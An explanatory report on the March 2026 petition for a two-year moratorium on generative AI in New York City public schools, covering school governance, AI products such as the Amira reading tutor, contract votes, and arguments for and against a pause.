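# The March 2026 protest for an AI moratorium in New York City schools

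## What happened on March 14, 2026, and who had the power to act?

On Saturday, March 14, 2026, Kamar Samuels, the Chancellor who heads New York City's public school system, held a town hall at the Martin Luther King Jr. Educational Campus in Manhattan. Parents campaigning against artificial intelligence (AI) in the schools handed out flyers there, and a middle school student gave Samuels a petition for a two-year moratorium on AI in the schools. Six months later, the city imposed a shorter and narrower pause, which bars students through eighth grade from using generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound on request) for one school year.

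The town hall was part of a listening tour. Mayor Zohran Mamdani had named Samuels, a former teacher, principal and district superintendent, as chancellor on December 31, 2025. In early February, the New York City Department of Education (DOE), which also calls itself New York City Public Schools, published ten tour dates, two in each borough, in NYC Public Schools' *Chancellor Kamar H. Samuels Announces Dates For Public Engagement Tour*. The announced themes were safety, academic rigor and integration, with no mention of AI. New chancellors customarily make such tours, according to West Side Spirit's *Chancellor Will Visit 2 Manhattan Schools on 5 Borough Tour* (2026), a preview by two Chalkbeat reporters. Samuels described this one as a way to give families "a real seat at the table" when the DOE makes decisions.

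Megan McGibney covered the action for BK Reader, a Brooklyn news site, in *Brooklyn Parents And Teachers Take Aim at AI in Schools*, an article mostly about the DOE's AI guidance. It names two of the adults who handed out flyers. Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn mother of three, founded Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces (PACES) and sits on a parent council in southern Brooklyn. Craig Garrett, the father of a first grader in Williamsburg, had started District 14 Families for Human Learning a couple of months earlier, after learning that some classrooms used Amira, an AI tutor that listens to young children read aloud and responds. "Several other education advocates" joined them. The student who handed over the petition before the meeting began was Clancy's son.

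Samuels told the campaigners that he heard them and that the schools had to work out how to function in a changed world. "This is a huge, huge deal," he said. "We cannot make fear paralyze us." He neither accepted nor refused the moratorium in the words McGibney reported, but his remark about fear suggests that he did not then think a halt was the answer.

Clancy gave her own account six days later in *To Resist AI, We Punch Up, Not Down*, in the PACES Newsletter. She wrote that the petition had 1,400 signatures and that Audrey Watters, a well-known critic of education technology, attended. She also wrote that the DOE called the police on the group and that her daughter, on rollerblades, gave the officers flyers. Clancy is the only source for the police involvement, which McGibney's article does not mention. Clancy had advertised a cheerful event with "songs, snacks, and signs".

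Teachers' role on the day is less clear. BK Reader quotes three teachers critical of AI in classrooms, Liat Olenick, Martina Meijer and Lauren Monaco, but does not report that any of them attended the town hall. Teachers were certainly part of the wider campaign. That month, AIM Coalition's *AI Moratorium Coalition Rejects DOE Inadequate AI Guidance* (2026) listed nine member groups of the coalition, the alliance behind the moratorium demand. They included parent, privacy and climate groups, as well as MORE-UFT, a caucus inside the city's teachers' union, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT).

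The protest was small, though neither Clancy nor McGibney gives a head count. Larger rallies followed at City Hall. At the first, on April 16, children and parents delivered the petition to the mayor's office. Class Size Matters' *Parents, Teachers, Students and Advocates Rally at City Hall* (2026) gives the organisers' count at that point as nearly 2,000 signatures, while a Daily News report carried by ArcaMax gives more than 2,200. By early June the same coalition had rallied there again, with the actress Ilana Glazer, according to a later report carried by ArcaMax.

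The March 14 action was also one of several attempts to raise AI on the tour. Clancy asked her readers to attend later stops and offered them talking points. *Our Schools. Our City. Our Future* presents the DOE's findings from the ten meetings, and Manhattan's is the only borough summary that mentions concerns about AI and digital technology. Manhattan had two stops, so the summary cannot show what the campaigners achieved on March 14 in particular. The DOE also recorded a milder request from families across the city for clear guidance on how pupils and teachers may use AI, which a family could want without wanting a moratorium.

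### The date

McGibney dated the town hall to March 15 in both her text and her photo captions, but almost all the other evidence points to March 14. The DOE announced that date in February. When it later revised its calendar, NYC Public Schools' *Our Schools. Our Future*, to mark two other stops as moved, it left this one on Saturday, March 14, from 10:30 a.m. to noon. Clancy invited people to a "March 14 rally" in PACES Newsletter's *Our Lethal Week in AI* (2026), sent on March 6, and on March 20 she wrote that the event had taken place "last Saturday". March 15 was a Sunday, and the DOE scheduled no Sunday stops.

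One other small piece of evidence favours the later date. In PACES Newsletter's *Making the Case for Humans*, Clancy urged readers to "come join us tomorrow in Manhattan", and the newsletter's archive page, PACES Newsletter (2026), lists that issue under March 14. But she most likely wrote it on Friday evening, because she describes a Wednesday meeting and another the day after, and signs off to read bedtime stories. McGibney was writing at least ten days after the event, since her article reports the guidance that the DOE released on March 24.

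Snow forced the DOE to move the other Manhattan meeting from February 24 to March 23, as NYC Public School Parents' *"Conversations with the Chancellor" starting next week* (2026) recorded at the time. The March 14 meeting was originally sixth of the ten, so it became the fifth to take place.

### Who runs the schools

New York City has the largest school system in the United States, with about 1,600 schools. *Thank You, Teachers* (NYC Public Schools, 2026) puts the number of teachers and other educators at nearly 81,000. The AIM Coalition puts enrollment at 900,000, which is consistent with the city's figures. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) estimated that the September ban would affect nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of enrollment.

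State law puts the mayor in charge of New York City's public schools, an arrangement called mayoral control. The mayor appoints the Chancellor, who runs the DOE and sets its policies from day to day. The mayor also appoints a majority of the Panel for Educational Policy (PEP), the citywide board that votes on school contracts and on opening and closing schools. In most American school districts, voters elect a school board, which hires a superintendent.

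For years the panel mostly approved whatever the mayor wanted. That has changed partly because of a new law, according to *NYC Schools Advisory Panel Exerts Influence Over School Closures*, a Daily News article republished by GovTech. In 2022 the state legislature gave panel members one-year terms, so a mayor can no longer dismiss an appointee mid-term for voting against the mayor's wishes and has to wait until summer to decline to reappoint them. As a result, in the spring of 2026 Mamdani still had mayoral seats filled by appointees of his predecessor, Eric Adams. Gregory Faulkner, the panel's chair, called the new relationship "co-governance".

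The panel could hinder AI projects. In late April, Samuels withdrew a plan for an AI-focused high school, Next Generation High School, days before the panel was due to vote on it. Faulkner said the school had "almost no support" among members, who worried about AI, the school's selective admissions and how little the DOE had consulted parents. Mamdani denied that a shortage of votes was the reason and said families needed more time to discuss the plan. But Lisa Marks, a Manhattan mother who would have considered the school for her seventh grader, told the Daily News that the option would have been good for the city. Later, the administration could not find enough panel votes for another deal, Chalkbeat reported, as members faced growing pressure to examine technology contracts.

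The power to reject contracts is limited, however. It can keep the DOE from buying a product or renewing a purchase, but it does not set rules for how pupils may use software their school already has, or a free chatbot that needs no contract. The panel's chair, Faulkner, also did not speak as an opponent of AI in March, and described "integrating AI responsibly" as a top priority for the panel in the DOE's announcement of its guidance (NYC Public Schools, 2026).

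The Community Education Councils (CECs) sit below the panel, one for each of the city's 32 local school districts. Most of their members are parents. The councils approve changes to school zoning lines in their districts, but on most other matters they can only advise. Clancy, a member of the District 20 council in Brooklyn, has called the councils "entirely performative". Her council was the first to pass a resolution for a two-year moratorium on AI, in December 2025, and she says it received no response. Five councils had passed such resolutions by March 24, according to the AIM Coalition. The resolutions were not binding, but unlike a petition, they were votes by official parent bodies in several parts of the city, and the organisers could cite them when they asked to meet the Chancellor.

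### What a moratorium on AI would cover

A moratorium is a pause that ends on a set date unless officials renew it. Its supporters usually want time to write rules or gather evidence. A school system can pause the use of a product, the purchase of it, or both. Chalkbeat reported that in early July Samuels announced a moratorium on software purchases to give New York City time to write a stronger AI policy. The pause on pupils' use followed in September.

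The effect of a pause also depends on which software it covers. *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, a guide for families from NYC Public Schools, defines artificial intelligence as any computer system that finds patterns, makes predictions or creates content. Generative AI is the kind that creates new material, such as text, images or audio, in response to a user's instructions. By these definitions, a program that only predicts which arithmetic problem a child should try next is AI but not generative AI, while a chatbot that writes a paragraph about the Civil War on request is generative AI.

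Student-facing AI is AI that students use themselves. A chatbot is student-facing when a seventh grader asks it for help with an essay, but not when a teacher uses it to plan a lesson or draft a message to parents. A rule about student-facing tools can therefore change who may use a product without removing it from schools.

The campaigners did not always ask for a halt to the same kinds of AI. Leonie Haimson, who co-chairs the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, titled her petition *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*. But in its March 24 statement, the coalition asked the mayor to halt "any implementation of AI", a far wider category, and several of its members spoke simply of AI in schools. The September policy is much narrower. It covers only pupils' use of generative AI, applies to the grades below high school, with limits on use in high schools, and lasts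 one year.

### Who could say yes

The campaign needed a decision from Mamdani or Samuels, and Haimson addressed the petition to both. Its introduction still calls Mamdani the "Mayor-elect", which suggests that she drafted it before he took office in January. At the April rally, Kaliris Salas, a parent from East Harlem, said that because of mayoral control Mamdani could "tell the chancellor, you got two years", according to the report on ArcaMax. Later events supported her view of who had the power. The Chancellor paused the software purchases, and the mayor and Chancellor together announced the September moratorium.

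More than half the members of the City Council, the city's legislature, signed a letter to the mayor in favour of a two-year moratorium, according to MORE-UFT. Like the parent councils' resolutions, the letter could add pressure, but the decision was still Mamdani's.

The coalition was asking the mayor to use a power that some of its members thought he should not have. MORE-UFT calls mayoral control undemocratic. Alina Lewis, who sits with Clancy on the District 20 council, said in the coalition's March statement that the DOE's failure to consult parents on AI showed that mayoral control as a whole had failed. But mayoral control had one advantage for the campaign, since a single official could grant its demand without a vote.

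Mamdani had his own reasons to listen. As a candidate he had promised to end mayoral control, but he reversed himself hours before his inauguration. By spring he was asking the state for a four-year extension while promising parents more of a say. Chalkbeat wrote that the AI high school was withdrawn at a delicate moment in that effort. The DOE had advertised the tour as a chance for families to shape decisions, which made it a natural place to test his promise. Clancy, writing for the children's advocacy group Fairplay, reported that Samuels and his staff later gave the coalition a longer hearing at a meeting, where it presented the petition and its demand for a two-year moratorium.

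Samuels was still Chancellor in early December 2026. Kim (2026) reported in *Mamdani's schools chancellor to announce NYC education plan. Will it satisfy critics?*, for the news site Gothamist, that Samuels and the mayor expected to release their first detailed education plan within weeks, after parents and education experts criticized them for setting out no vision for the schools.

### Timeline

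- **December 2025:** The District 20 parent council passes the first CEC resolution for a two-year AI moratorium.
- **March 14, 2026:** Campaigners give Samuels their petition at the Manhattan town hall.
- **March 24, 2026:** The DOE releases preliminary guidance on AI.
- **April 16, 2026:** The coalition rallies at City Hall.
- **Late April 2026:** Samuels withdraws the plan for an AI-focused high school.
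- **Early July 2026:** Samuels announces a pause on software purchases.
- **September 2, 2026:** Mamdani and Samuels announce the one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI.
- **December 2026:** The mayor and Chancellor prepare to release their education plan.

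## How had AI entered the city's classrooms before the protest?

### The ChatGPT ban and its reversal

The DOE's first rule on generative AI, in January 2023, blocked ChatGPT on the department's devices and networks for both teachers and students, weeks after OpenAI released the chatbot. A spokesperson, Jenna Lyle, cited harm to learning and concerns about the safety and accuracy of the content, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*. Students could still use ChatGPT at home, and schools could request access to study the technology. Adam Stevens, a history teacher at Brooklyn Technical High School, thought the block was counterproductive and said people had voiced the same fears about Google 15 or 20 years earlier.

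By February, then-Chancellor David Banks was looking for "guardrails" that would let schools use the chatbot, according to City & State's *After banning ChatGPT, NYC Schools consider how to use it* (2023). In May, Banks wrote in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* (2023) that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what generative AI could do for students and teachers. He also played down the ban, explaining that ChatGPT had joined YouTube, Netflix and Roblox on a list of sites that schools had to request access to. Banks did not announce in the essay that ChatGPT had come off the list, but Bloomberg Law's *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After 'Knee-Jerk' Ban* (2023) reported on May 18 that the city had lifted the ban.

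Banks promised teachers a toolkit and a place to share what they learned. That October the city announced an AI Policy Lab to guide its approach, Klein (2023) reported in Education Week's *180 Degree Turn*. By late 2024, DOE officials were saying that AI would "revolutionize" the school system, but they had not given schools clear guidelines for using it in class, according to Chalkbeat's *Financial watchdog urges NYC schools to withdraw $1.9 million proposal* (2024). The DOE did not publish citywide guidance until March 24, 2026.

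In June 2025 the DOE set up a working group to help write rules and appointed Haimson, who later started the moratorium petition, to it. She soon complained that officials were withholding information from the group. In testimony she published that October in *Good news! AI contracts did not get approved last night*, Haimson (2025) said a DOE official had refused to list the AI products in schools because of non-disclosure agreements with the vendors. The official had told the group that more than 84,000 teachers and other staff had received AI training materials, but would not show it the materials.

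*NYC paused AI in its classrooms* (2026), an analysis by the civic technology group BetaNYC, notes that a city report on algorithmic tools for 2025 named seven of the DOE's AI tools and their vendors, including Microsoft. So confidentiality agreements cannot have covered every AI product the DOE used. They may still have covered some of the classroom products that parents were asking about, since Amira's vendor is not among those BetaNYC lists.

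### Rules that schools wrote for themselves

Without citywide rules, teachers largely decided for themselves whether and how to use AI, the New York Times reported in an article that The Star republished as *In NYC classes, teachers can use AI to plan* (2026). Some used it to draft emails or lesson plans, while others avoided it.

A few schools wrote AI policies. Chalkbeat's *NYC's Education Dept. is releasing a long-awaited AI policy* (2026), which draws on interviews at 10 schools, gives its most detailed example from East Side Community School in Manhattan. By the spring of 2025, staff there were meeting several times a week with students they suspected of misusing AI. Joe Vincente, an assistant principal, formed a staff committee, asked students and parents for their views, and hired substitute teachers so the committee could work undisturbed in the library. The resulting 12-page draft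 policy prohibits students from using generative AI for schoolwork or assessments unless staff supervise them.

East Side had a particular reason to be strict because it belongs to a group of schools whose students can graduate by completing portfolios of work instead of taking the state's Regents exams. Students can more easily use a chatbot to cheat on a portfolio than on a supervised exam. Vincente thought that students who could read critically and write well would "be able to learn AI if they need to".

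Brooklyn Collaborative School left more to the teacher, asking staff to give each assignment a "traffic light" that listed a few permitted uses of AI under green, uses that called for caution under yellow, and forbidden uses under red. Williamsburg Charter High School banned ChatGPT on school devices, according to Jeremiah Dickerson, a senior who doubted that a ban would prepare him for a college where AI was everywhere. At Sunset Park High School and John Bowne High School, teachers who had attended training sponsored by the American Federation of Teachers, the UFT's national parent, helped start faculty committees.

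Many schools had no formal discussion of AI. A Brooklyn high school English teacher, who asked Chalkbeat not to name her, said her administrators did not see how big the problem was and gave her no support. Jessica Radin, who teaches social studies at The Beacon School in Manhattan, went back to paper and had her students do all their writing in class. The essays were shorter and took up teaching time, but she got to know her students' writing better. Stevens, the teacher who had opposed the 2023 block, was now warning his students that relying on AI would put them at a disadvantage in college.

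These rules mostly covered students who used a chatbot on their own and included less about AI in the school's own software.

### How AI products reached students

AI entered classrooms partly through ordinary purchases. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* reports that principals could make smaller purchases directly from a vendor, but generally had to choose a company with a citywide contract for larger ones. The PEP votes on the DOE's contracts, so the larger deals were the most likely to be debated publicly.

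Products also had to pass a privacy and security review, the Enterprise Request Management Application (ERMA), which the DOE created in 2023 for all outside technology vendors. According to Chalkbeat's report on the March guidance, free tools did not have to go through the review, and it had no guidelines for judging whether an AI product was biased or helped students learn. Naveed Hasan, a member of a DOE working group on data privacy, compared free AI products to TikTok, which was "unregulated until school networks blocked it".

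AI also entered classrooms through curricula and software that schools already used. These products are harder to count because companies and officials disagree about which ones contain AI. In September 2026 Ailish Brady, the mayor's education adviser, said the publisher Houghton Mifflin Harcourt would turn off the AI components in the digital version of Into Reading, the most popular of the three reading curricula that the city lets elementary schools choose from. A company spokesperson replied that the curriculum had no student-facing AI. In October, Chalkbeat obtained the DOE's list of 38 products with AI features that broke the new policy (*NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools*, 2026). The list included widely used reading and math curricula, assessment tools and a chatbot that the DOE had built. Several companies said they did not know why their products were on it.

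Other software only arguably fits the definition. i-Ready, a program that schools use mostly for math, chooses questions based on each child's earlier answers. About 750 city schools use products from its maker, Curriculum Associates, according to a DOE spokesperson quoted in Greenpointers' *Greenpoint and Williamsburg Parents Call for Increased Tech Guidelines and Transparency* (2026). Parents in those neighborhoods objected to both i-Ready and Amira, but a ban on generative AI would not necessarily cover a program that only chooses the next question.

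Schools did not have to buy chatbots separately. The Star's *AI high school is put on hold after parental backlash* (2026), a republished New York Times article, reports that Google's Gemini comes preloaded on many students' school-issued Chromebooks and that by April 2026 high school students in Queens were asking it how to improve their essays. In WNYC's *AI Creeps Into the Classroom*, a radio interview that same month, New Yorker writer Jessica Winter said that her sixth grader's school Chromebook came with Gemini tools that kept offering to help the girl write or to "beautify" her slides, and that the girl could not turn them off. Winter's family had moved from New York City to Massachusetts, so this was not a city laptop, and she said that whether a student can disable the tools depends on the settings.

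Nobody outside the DOE could say how much schools were using AI. City officials admitted in September that they had little hard data on it, and they declined to release their survey of schools on the subject.

### Amira, the reading tutor

Parents mentioned Amira more often than any other product. EPS Learning, a Maryland company, offered the city the software, which is named after the cartoon tutor on the screen. A child wearing a headset reads a story aloud while the software listens. If the child hesitates or makes a mistake, Amira may help sound out the word, show a picture of what it means, or say it, according to Common Sense Media, which reviewed the home version. It sometimes interrupts with a multiple-choice question, and children earn stickers as they read. The software also reports each child's progress to the teacher and screens for risk of dyslexia.

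The Baltimore Banner's *How an AI bot helps Baltimore County kids learn to read* describes a kindergarten where children used Amira for 12 minutes at a time and a recommended 30 minutes a week. They had two and a half hours of reading instruction a day. At the start of the year, some microphones failed and the program did not pick up some children's accents. New York schools may have used Amira differently.

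Counts of the New York schools that used Amira are rough, and the main ones come from the companies that sell it. In December 2024 a consultant for EPS Learning said 46,000 students in 162 city schools had used it. In September 2026 an Amira spokesperson told Chalkbeat that 222 schools were using it, or about one in seven of the city's schools. The share of elementary schools must be higher, because the product is mainly for young readers. The company counts suggest growth of more than a third in under two years, though the 2024 count may include schools that had already stopped using Amira. An article in Intelligencer, which Greenpointers quotes, gave a figure of around 150 schools since 2024.

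It is also unclear which children the DOE meant Amira for. Lyle said in 2024 that only "select students struggling with reading" used it. But Amira Learning told the city's teachers on an undated web page, *Amira is available for all K-6 schools in New York City!*, that the program was free for them, that their students already had accounts, and that it tutored "every student".

Parents often heard about AI tutors from their children. Liat Olenick, a Brooklyn teacher, told BK Reader that a child might come home and talk about a "friend who I read to", and the friend would turn out to be a chatbot. She did not name the product, but the description fits Amira. She said there had been no system-wide communication. Amira Learning wrote a letter for schools to send to families in the 2025–26 school year. The letter says the platform runs on artificial intelligence, but it is unknown whether New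 York schools sent it.

Some parents who raised objections got little response. Tim Requarth, a parent in District 14, which covers Greenpoint and Williamsburg, told Greenpointers that when he raised concerns about AI and learning at a district meeting, an official said the district was under "a contractual obligation that we've already made". By June 2026 the DOE was distancing itself from that approach, and a spokesperson told Greenpointers that the previous administration had "hit the gas on AI without genuine family engagement".

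### The contract votes

The DOE tried to buy Amira on a larger scale in December 2024, with a $1.9 million contract. City records showed that the DOE had already spent at least $1.4 million with EPS Learning over two years. The day before the PEP was due to vote on the contract, Brad Lander, the city comptroller and a candidate for mayor, asked the DOE to withdraw it until the department had studied the effects of such tools and written a policy on them.

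The DOE first called Lander's statement "knee-jerk" and defended the plan. Lyle said that no school would have to use Amira, that schools had used it for years, and that it would not interfere with the city's overhaul of reading instruction or its dyslexia screening. Chalkbeat's *NYC withdraws $1.9 million proposal for AI reading tutor* (2024) reported that the DOE withdrew the contract two hours later. The company called Amira a proven product that ran on a closed network. Faulkner, the panel's chair, said the DOE had not clearly shown that Amira worked in the schools that already had it. Susan Neuman, a literacy expert at New York University who had seen a demonstration, thought it looked promising but wanted a small pilot before the city spent that much.

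The withdrawal stopped the new contract but did not remove Amira from schools that already had it. Lander's office did not answer when Chalkbeat asked whether those schools should be allowed to keep it.

The panel considered Amira again on October 29, 2025, along with AI products from two other vendors, Lumi and Kiddom. It approved none of the three contracts, according to Haimson, who testified against them that night. She asked the panel to wait for independent security audits and peer-reviewed research showing that the products helped students learn. She also raised concerns about the tools' environmental impact and their use of student data. In her post, she wrote that the Chancellor and DOE officials pushed for the contracts, but she did not give their reasons.

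Haimson had campaigned successfully against the contracts, and her account gives no vote count. The day after the meeting, she wrote that the contracts "did NOT get approved" and that Amira had now been "withdrawn or turned down for the third time", but by December she wrote that the panel had "voted down" all three. It is therefore safe to say only that, by her account, the contracts failed.

The DOE brought the rejected AI products back within two months. The panel's agenda for December 17 had four AI products, and Haimson (2025), in *Letter to PEP members on why they should vote down AI products*, said members had rejected three of them in October. She also criticized Khan Academy, a nonprofit that makes online lessons, for its AI's factual errors, so the fourth product seems to have been Khan Academy's. Haimson objected that EPS Learning collected children's voices, and she accused the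 DOE of a "last minute push" before Mamdani took office.

The outcome of the December vote is uncertain. Haimson wrote before the meeting, and Chalkbeat's articles on the city's AI rules in March and September 2026 do not mention the result. Amira may have eventually received its contract, since Chalkbeat described the 38 products that the city restricted in September as existing citywide contracts, and Brady named Amira when she discussed them. But Mamdani called them "previously allowed programs", which could also mean software that the DOE had cleared for schools to buy themselves.

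## What did the protesters ask for, and what is the case against a pause?

### The terms of the petition

The petition that Clancy's son gave to Samuels calls for a two-year moratorium on generative AI in the city's public schools. Under Haimson's wording, the DOE would sign no new contracts for "products or curricula that use AI". Schools would also pause their use of "student-facing and student data-mining AI products", including AI built into a curriculum they already had. Data mining here means collecting students' personal information and using it for commercial purposes, such as improving a company's product. During the two years, the mayor and the Chancellor would set up a process for assessing how AI affects learning, privacy and the environment, and schools would introduce AI only after that.

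These terms are not quite consistent. The moratorium is on generative AI, but the ban on contracts covers any product that uses AI, so it could include software that generates nothing. It is also unclear whether schools would have to pause products that are student-facing or mine data, or only products that meet both conditions. The demand joins the conditions with "and", but an almost identical memo to Mamdani's transition team, NYC-DSA Tech Action's *Moratorium on Generative AI in NYC Public Schools*, uses "or". Under the memo's wording, schools would also have to stop using software that only teachers open, if its maker mined student data.

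Haimson's text otherwise leaves teachers' own use open. The pause on existing products would not apply to a teacher who asks a chatbot for a lesson plan without entering anything about students. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the coalition still wanted tighter limits on staff use in September. Haimson's text also has no rule on lessons about AI, no exemption for students with disabilities or English learners, and no distinction between a kindergartner and a high school senior. It does not specify what evidence would allow schools to resume using a product.

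Some supporters wanted slightly different things. In a June 9 letter to Mamdani and Samuels, posted by Class Size Matters (2026), 29 City Council members asked for a pause with no fixed length, until the city had developed "rigorous guardrails". They made an exception for "education on the multiple risks" of AI. In a City & State opinion article, *Dems and GOP agree, we need an AI moratorium* (2026), Clancy and Council Member Alexa Avilés described the letter as support for a two-year moratorium, but the two-year figure appears only in the letter's description of the petition.

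In *A Week Inside*, Clancy also phrased the demand as a condition, "no AI without protections" for children's thinking, mental health and privacy, for teachers' skills, and for honesty about the environment. A pause on those terms would last until the protections were in place, which could take six months or ten years.

### The AIM Coalition

The coalition formed in the fall of 2025, in the last months of the Adams administration. On December 6 it began gathering public support at a forum on the risks of AI in schools, where State Senator Kristen Gonzalez joined a panel of students, teachers, parents and other professionals. The petition was online by December 22. NYC Public School Parents' *Our forum on the risks of using AI in schools* (2025) announced it, along with a PACES toolkit that linked to resolutions for parent councils. The first signers were five organizations and ten individuals,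 including several teachers, members of two parent councils and Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University.

The nine groups that the coalition listed in March had different main causes. Class Size Matters campaigns for smaller classes and Climate Families NYC for action on climate change. The Alliance for Quality Education works on schools across the state, and NYC Kids PAC is a political action committee. NYC-DSA Tech Action is part of the city's chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America. Class Size Matters' press release for the April rally, *Parents, Teachers, Students and Advocates Rally at City Hall for a Moratorium* (2026), added Distraction-Free Schools NY to the list. By late June, Clancy and Avilés counted more than a dozen organizations. This mix probably explains why a petition about classrooms also covers electricity prices and drinking water. Clancy acknowledged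 "healthy disagreement over tactics and strategies" among the members.

Fortune's *Mamdani to New York City kids no AI until high school* (2026) describes Fairplay, the national children's group, as leading the coalition in April. The coalition's own lists do not include Fairplay, which wants a longer, national pause.

Some coalition members were Mamdani's political allies. *Mamdani allies urge him to issue moratorium on AI in schools* (Touré, 2026) reported that the Alliance for Quality Education had endorsed him and that another member, New Yorkers for Racially Just Public Schools, had met with his campaign. In a survey for NYC Kids PAC before the 2025 primary, Mamdani had accused Adams of a "cavalier approach" to AI in schools and promised to work with teachers, parents and students on guardrails before any expansion. He had not promised a moratorium, but the coalition could say it was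 holding him to his promise.

Four people did much of the talking. Haimson, who also runs Class Size Matters, told the New York Times in the article that The Star republished that parents' outrage over AI was as great as any she had seen in 25 years of working on city education issues. Clancy, who has a doctorate in political science and owns an editing business, founded PACES because she could not find the information parents needed. Liat Olenick, a teacher, parent and program director of Climate Families NYC, made the environmental case. Martina Meijer, a fourth grade teacher in Brooklyn, spoke for MORE-UFT, which also treats AI as a labor issue.

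### Signatures and resolutions

In her February 20 newsletter, *4 Things Making Me Mad About (Not Afraid of) AI*, Clancy asked readers to help the petition reach 1,000 signatures. The coalition claimed more than 1,500 on March 24 and nearly 2,000 at the April 16 rally, though the Daily News gave a somewhat higher count for the rally date. The total had passed 3,000 by May 27, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC Chancellor Kamar Samuels pledges stronger AI guardrails* (2026), and 4,000 by late June, according to Clancy and Avilés. MORE-UFT still gave the total as "more than 4,000" that summer.

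The campaign collected about 1,500 names in the three months before the DOE published its AI guidance and at least 2,500 in the three months after. The guidance seems to have helped more than anything the campaign had done itself, although the rallies and the fight over the AI high school happened in the same period.

Anyone could sign, including advocates and "other community member[s]", so the total is not a count of parents. It is also small for a school system of this size, and signatures cannot show what most parents want. Haimson's petition claims "overwhelming support for a moratorium from across the political spectrum", and the Council letter did attract both Republicans and democratic socialists. In April, Bamberger reported in *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani* that the guidance had "deeply divided" parents and teachers, some of whom were excited about AI or resigned to it. Samuels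 said the proposed AI high school had drawn a significant number of applications.

The parent councils moved more slowly. Five had passed moratorium resolutions by March, and only seven had by late June, fewer than a quarter of the councils.

Other local bodies shared the campaign's worries without asking for a halt. In January 2026 Community Board 12-Manhattan, a neighborhood advisory board in northern Manhattan, voted 35 to 0 for its *Resolution on Use of AI in K-12 Public Schools* (2026). The board repeated many of the campaign's claims about learning, bias and student data, but asked only for clear guidelines, public forums, a broader working group and strong protections. CEC3, the parent council in the district that Samuels led before he became Chancellor, acknowledged opportunities as well as challenges in its earlier resolution, *Regarding Responsible Implementation of Generative Artificial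 Intelligence in Public Schools* (2024).

### What the campaigners argued

The coalition and its members made these claims:

- Students who let AI do their thinking lose critical thinking skills and creativity, as well as some of the contact with teachers through which they learn.
- Chatbots can harm children's mental health, and some children have formed romantic attachments to them.
- Racial, ethnic and gender bias in AI models affects the feedback and material that students get.
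- AI companies mine students' data in violation of state privacy law, and some collect recordings of children's voices.
- Data centers add to climate change, consume drinking water and raise electricity prices.
- The city should spend its money on smaller classes, school buildings and child care instead of AI contracts.
- AI takes skill and professional judgment out of teaching.
- The DOE let AI into classrooms without asking parents or telling them much about it.

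Some of these claims could be true of one product and false of another, since a chatbot that writes essays and a tutor that corrects pronunciation do not pose the same risk to a child's thinking. The campaigners put the burden of proof on the other side, so they did not think they had to settle each case first.

### Who should have to prove their case

In its March guidance, the DOE admitted that nobody fully understands AI's long-term effects on how children learn, think and develop. The AIM Coalition called this the document's "one indisputable statement" and gave it as the reason for a moratorium. The coalition argued that schools using AI without knowing its effects are experimenting on children, and that those who want the experiment should first show that it is safe and does some good. Teachout said the DOE was "making children guinea pigs".

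Children also cannot easily refuse to use a chatbot. An adult who distrusts one can close it, but a first grader is unlikely to do so when a teacher has assigned it. Clancy recounted in the PACES Newsletter that she asked at a council meeting in March why she had to consent every time her child ate a snack at school when there was no such process for education technology.

Clancy had also objected to the idea that parents were afraid of AI, weeks before Samuels warned on March 14 against letting fear paralyze the schools. She wrote that she was "annoyed, but not afraid". Samuels later moved closer to her view, saying in May that he had thought school communities were fearful but had come to see anger and a lack of trust in institutions, data security and technology companies. Reassurance from the DOE may calm a frightened parent, but it will do little for one who distrusts the DOE and so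 has more reason to ask for evidence from someone else.

Another reason to demand proof early is that schools find it hard to abandon a product or method once they adopt it. Remapping Debate's *But our deal with the devil will be a good one* (2026), an opinion article on the guidance, cites balanced literacy, a reading method that the city kept for perhaps 20 years, long after it had clearly failed many students. Vendors and officials committed to a program have reasons to play down its problems. MORE-UFT added that companies could raise their prices once schools depended on them.

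The campaigners' favorite precedent was the ban on cellphones in schools. Haimson's petition calls it "an overwhelming success" that came ten years too late, and urges the city not to repeat the delay. But former mayor Michael Bloomberg (2025), in *AI won’t give American children the education they need*, wrote that New York had removed phones from its schools nearly 20 years earlier, with positive results. The city must have let them back in before the recent ban. That helps the campaigners in one way, since it suggests that officials can give up a sound rule under pressure.

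But the comparison with phones shows only that a school system can act too late, not that AI does the same kind of harm. Students mostly brought phones in for their own purposes, and phones were not sold to the city as reading tutors. Around the time of the April rally, Fairplay's director, Josh Golin, made a closer comparison to the Chromebooks and iPads that schools themselves had bought. He called the results "disastrous", but that claim needs its own evidence.

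The weakest part of the burden-of-proof argument is that the petition sets no standard of proof, so a supporter of AI could not know what would satisfy the campaigners. Clancy wrote in PACES Newsletter's *Not ALL AI"...On babies and bathwater and why we're winning* (2026) that there would be time later to sort out which uses were worthwhile. "But for now," she wrote, "we have a moratorium to win."

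A complete halt would also make some of the evidence harder to get. Vital City's *What a Better Public School AI Policy Would Look Like*, an essay on the September rules, agrees with the coalition that there is no definitive science yet on generative AI for learning, but concludes that teachers and students need more room for rigorous experiments. The city could study a product in a small trial with parents' consent while keeping it out of other classrooms, but the petition doesn't provide for trials.

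### The case against a pause

City officials mostly argued for going ahead with rules and seldom argued directly against a moratorium. They may have been blunter in private. Clancy wrote in May that someone working on AI for the city had told her a moratorium was "not on the table". Samuels later described the school system's initial attitude as "AI is here; we need to kind of figure it out."

When New York City Public Schools (2026) released the guidance in March, Samuels mainly argued that AI could make educators' work more efficient and leave them more time to support students. Dan Weisberg, a former first deputy chancellor, has argued that AI can help teachers find the students who are far behind, diagnose what they need and design makeup lessons. A pause on student-facing AI would still allow much of this. But the petition would also block new contracts and pause products that mine student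 data, so it could keep out the kind of tool Weisberg describes, depending on what the vendor did with the data.

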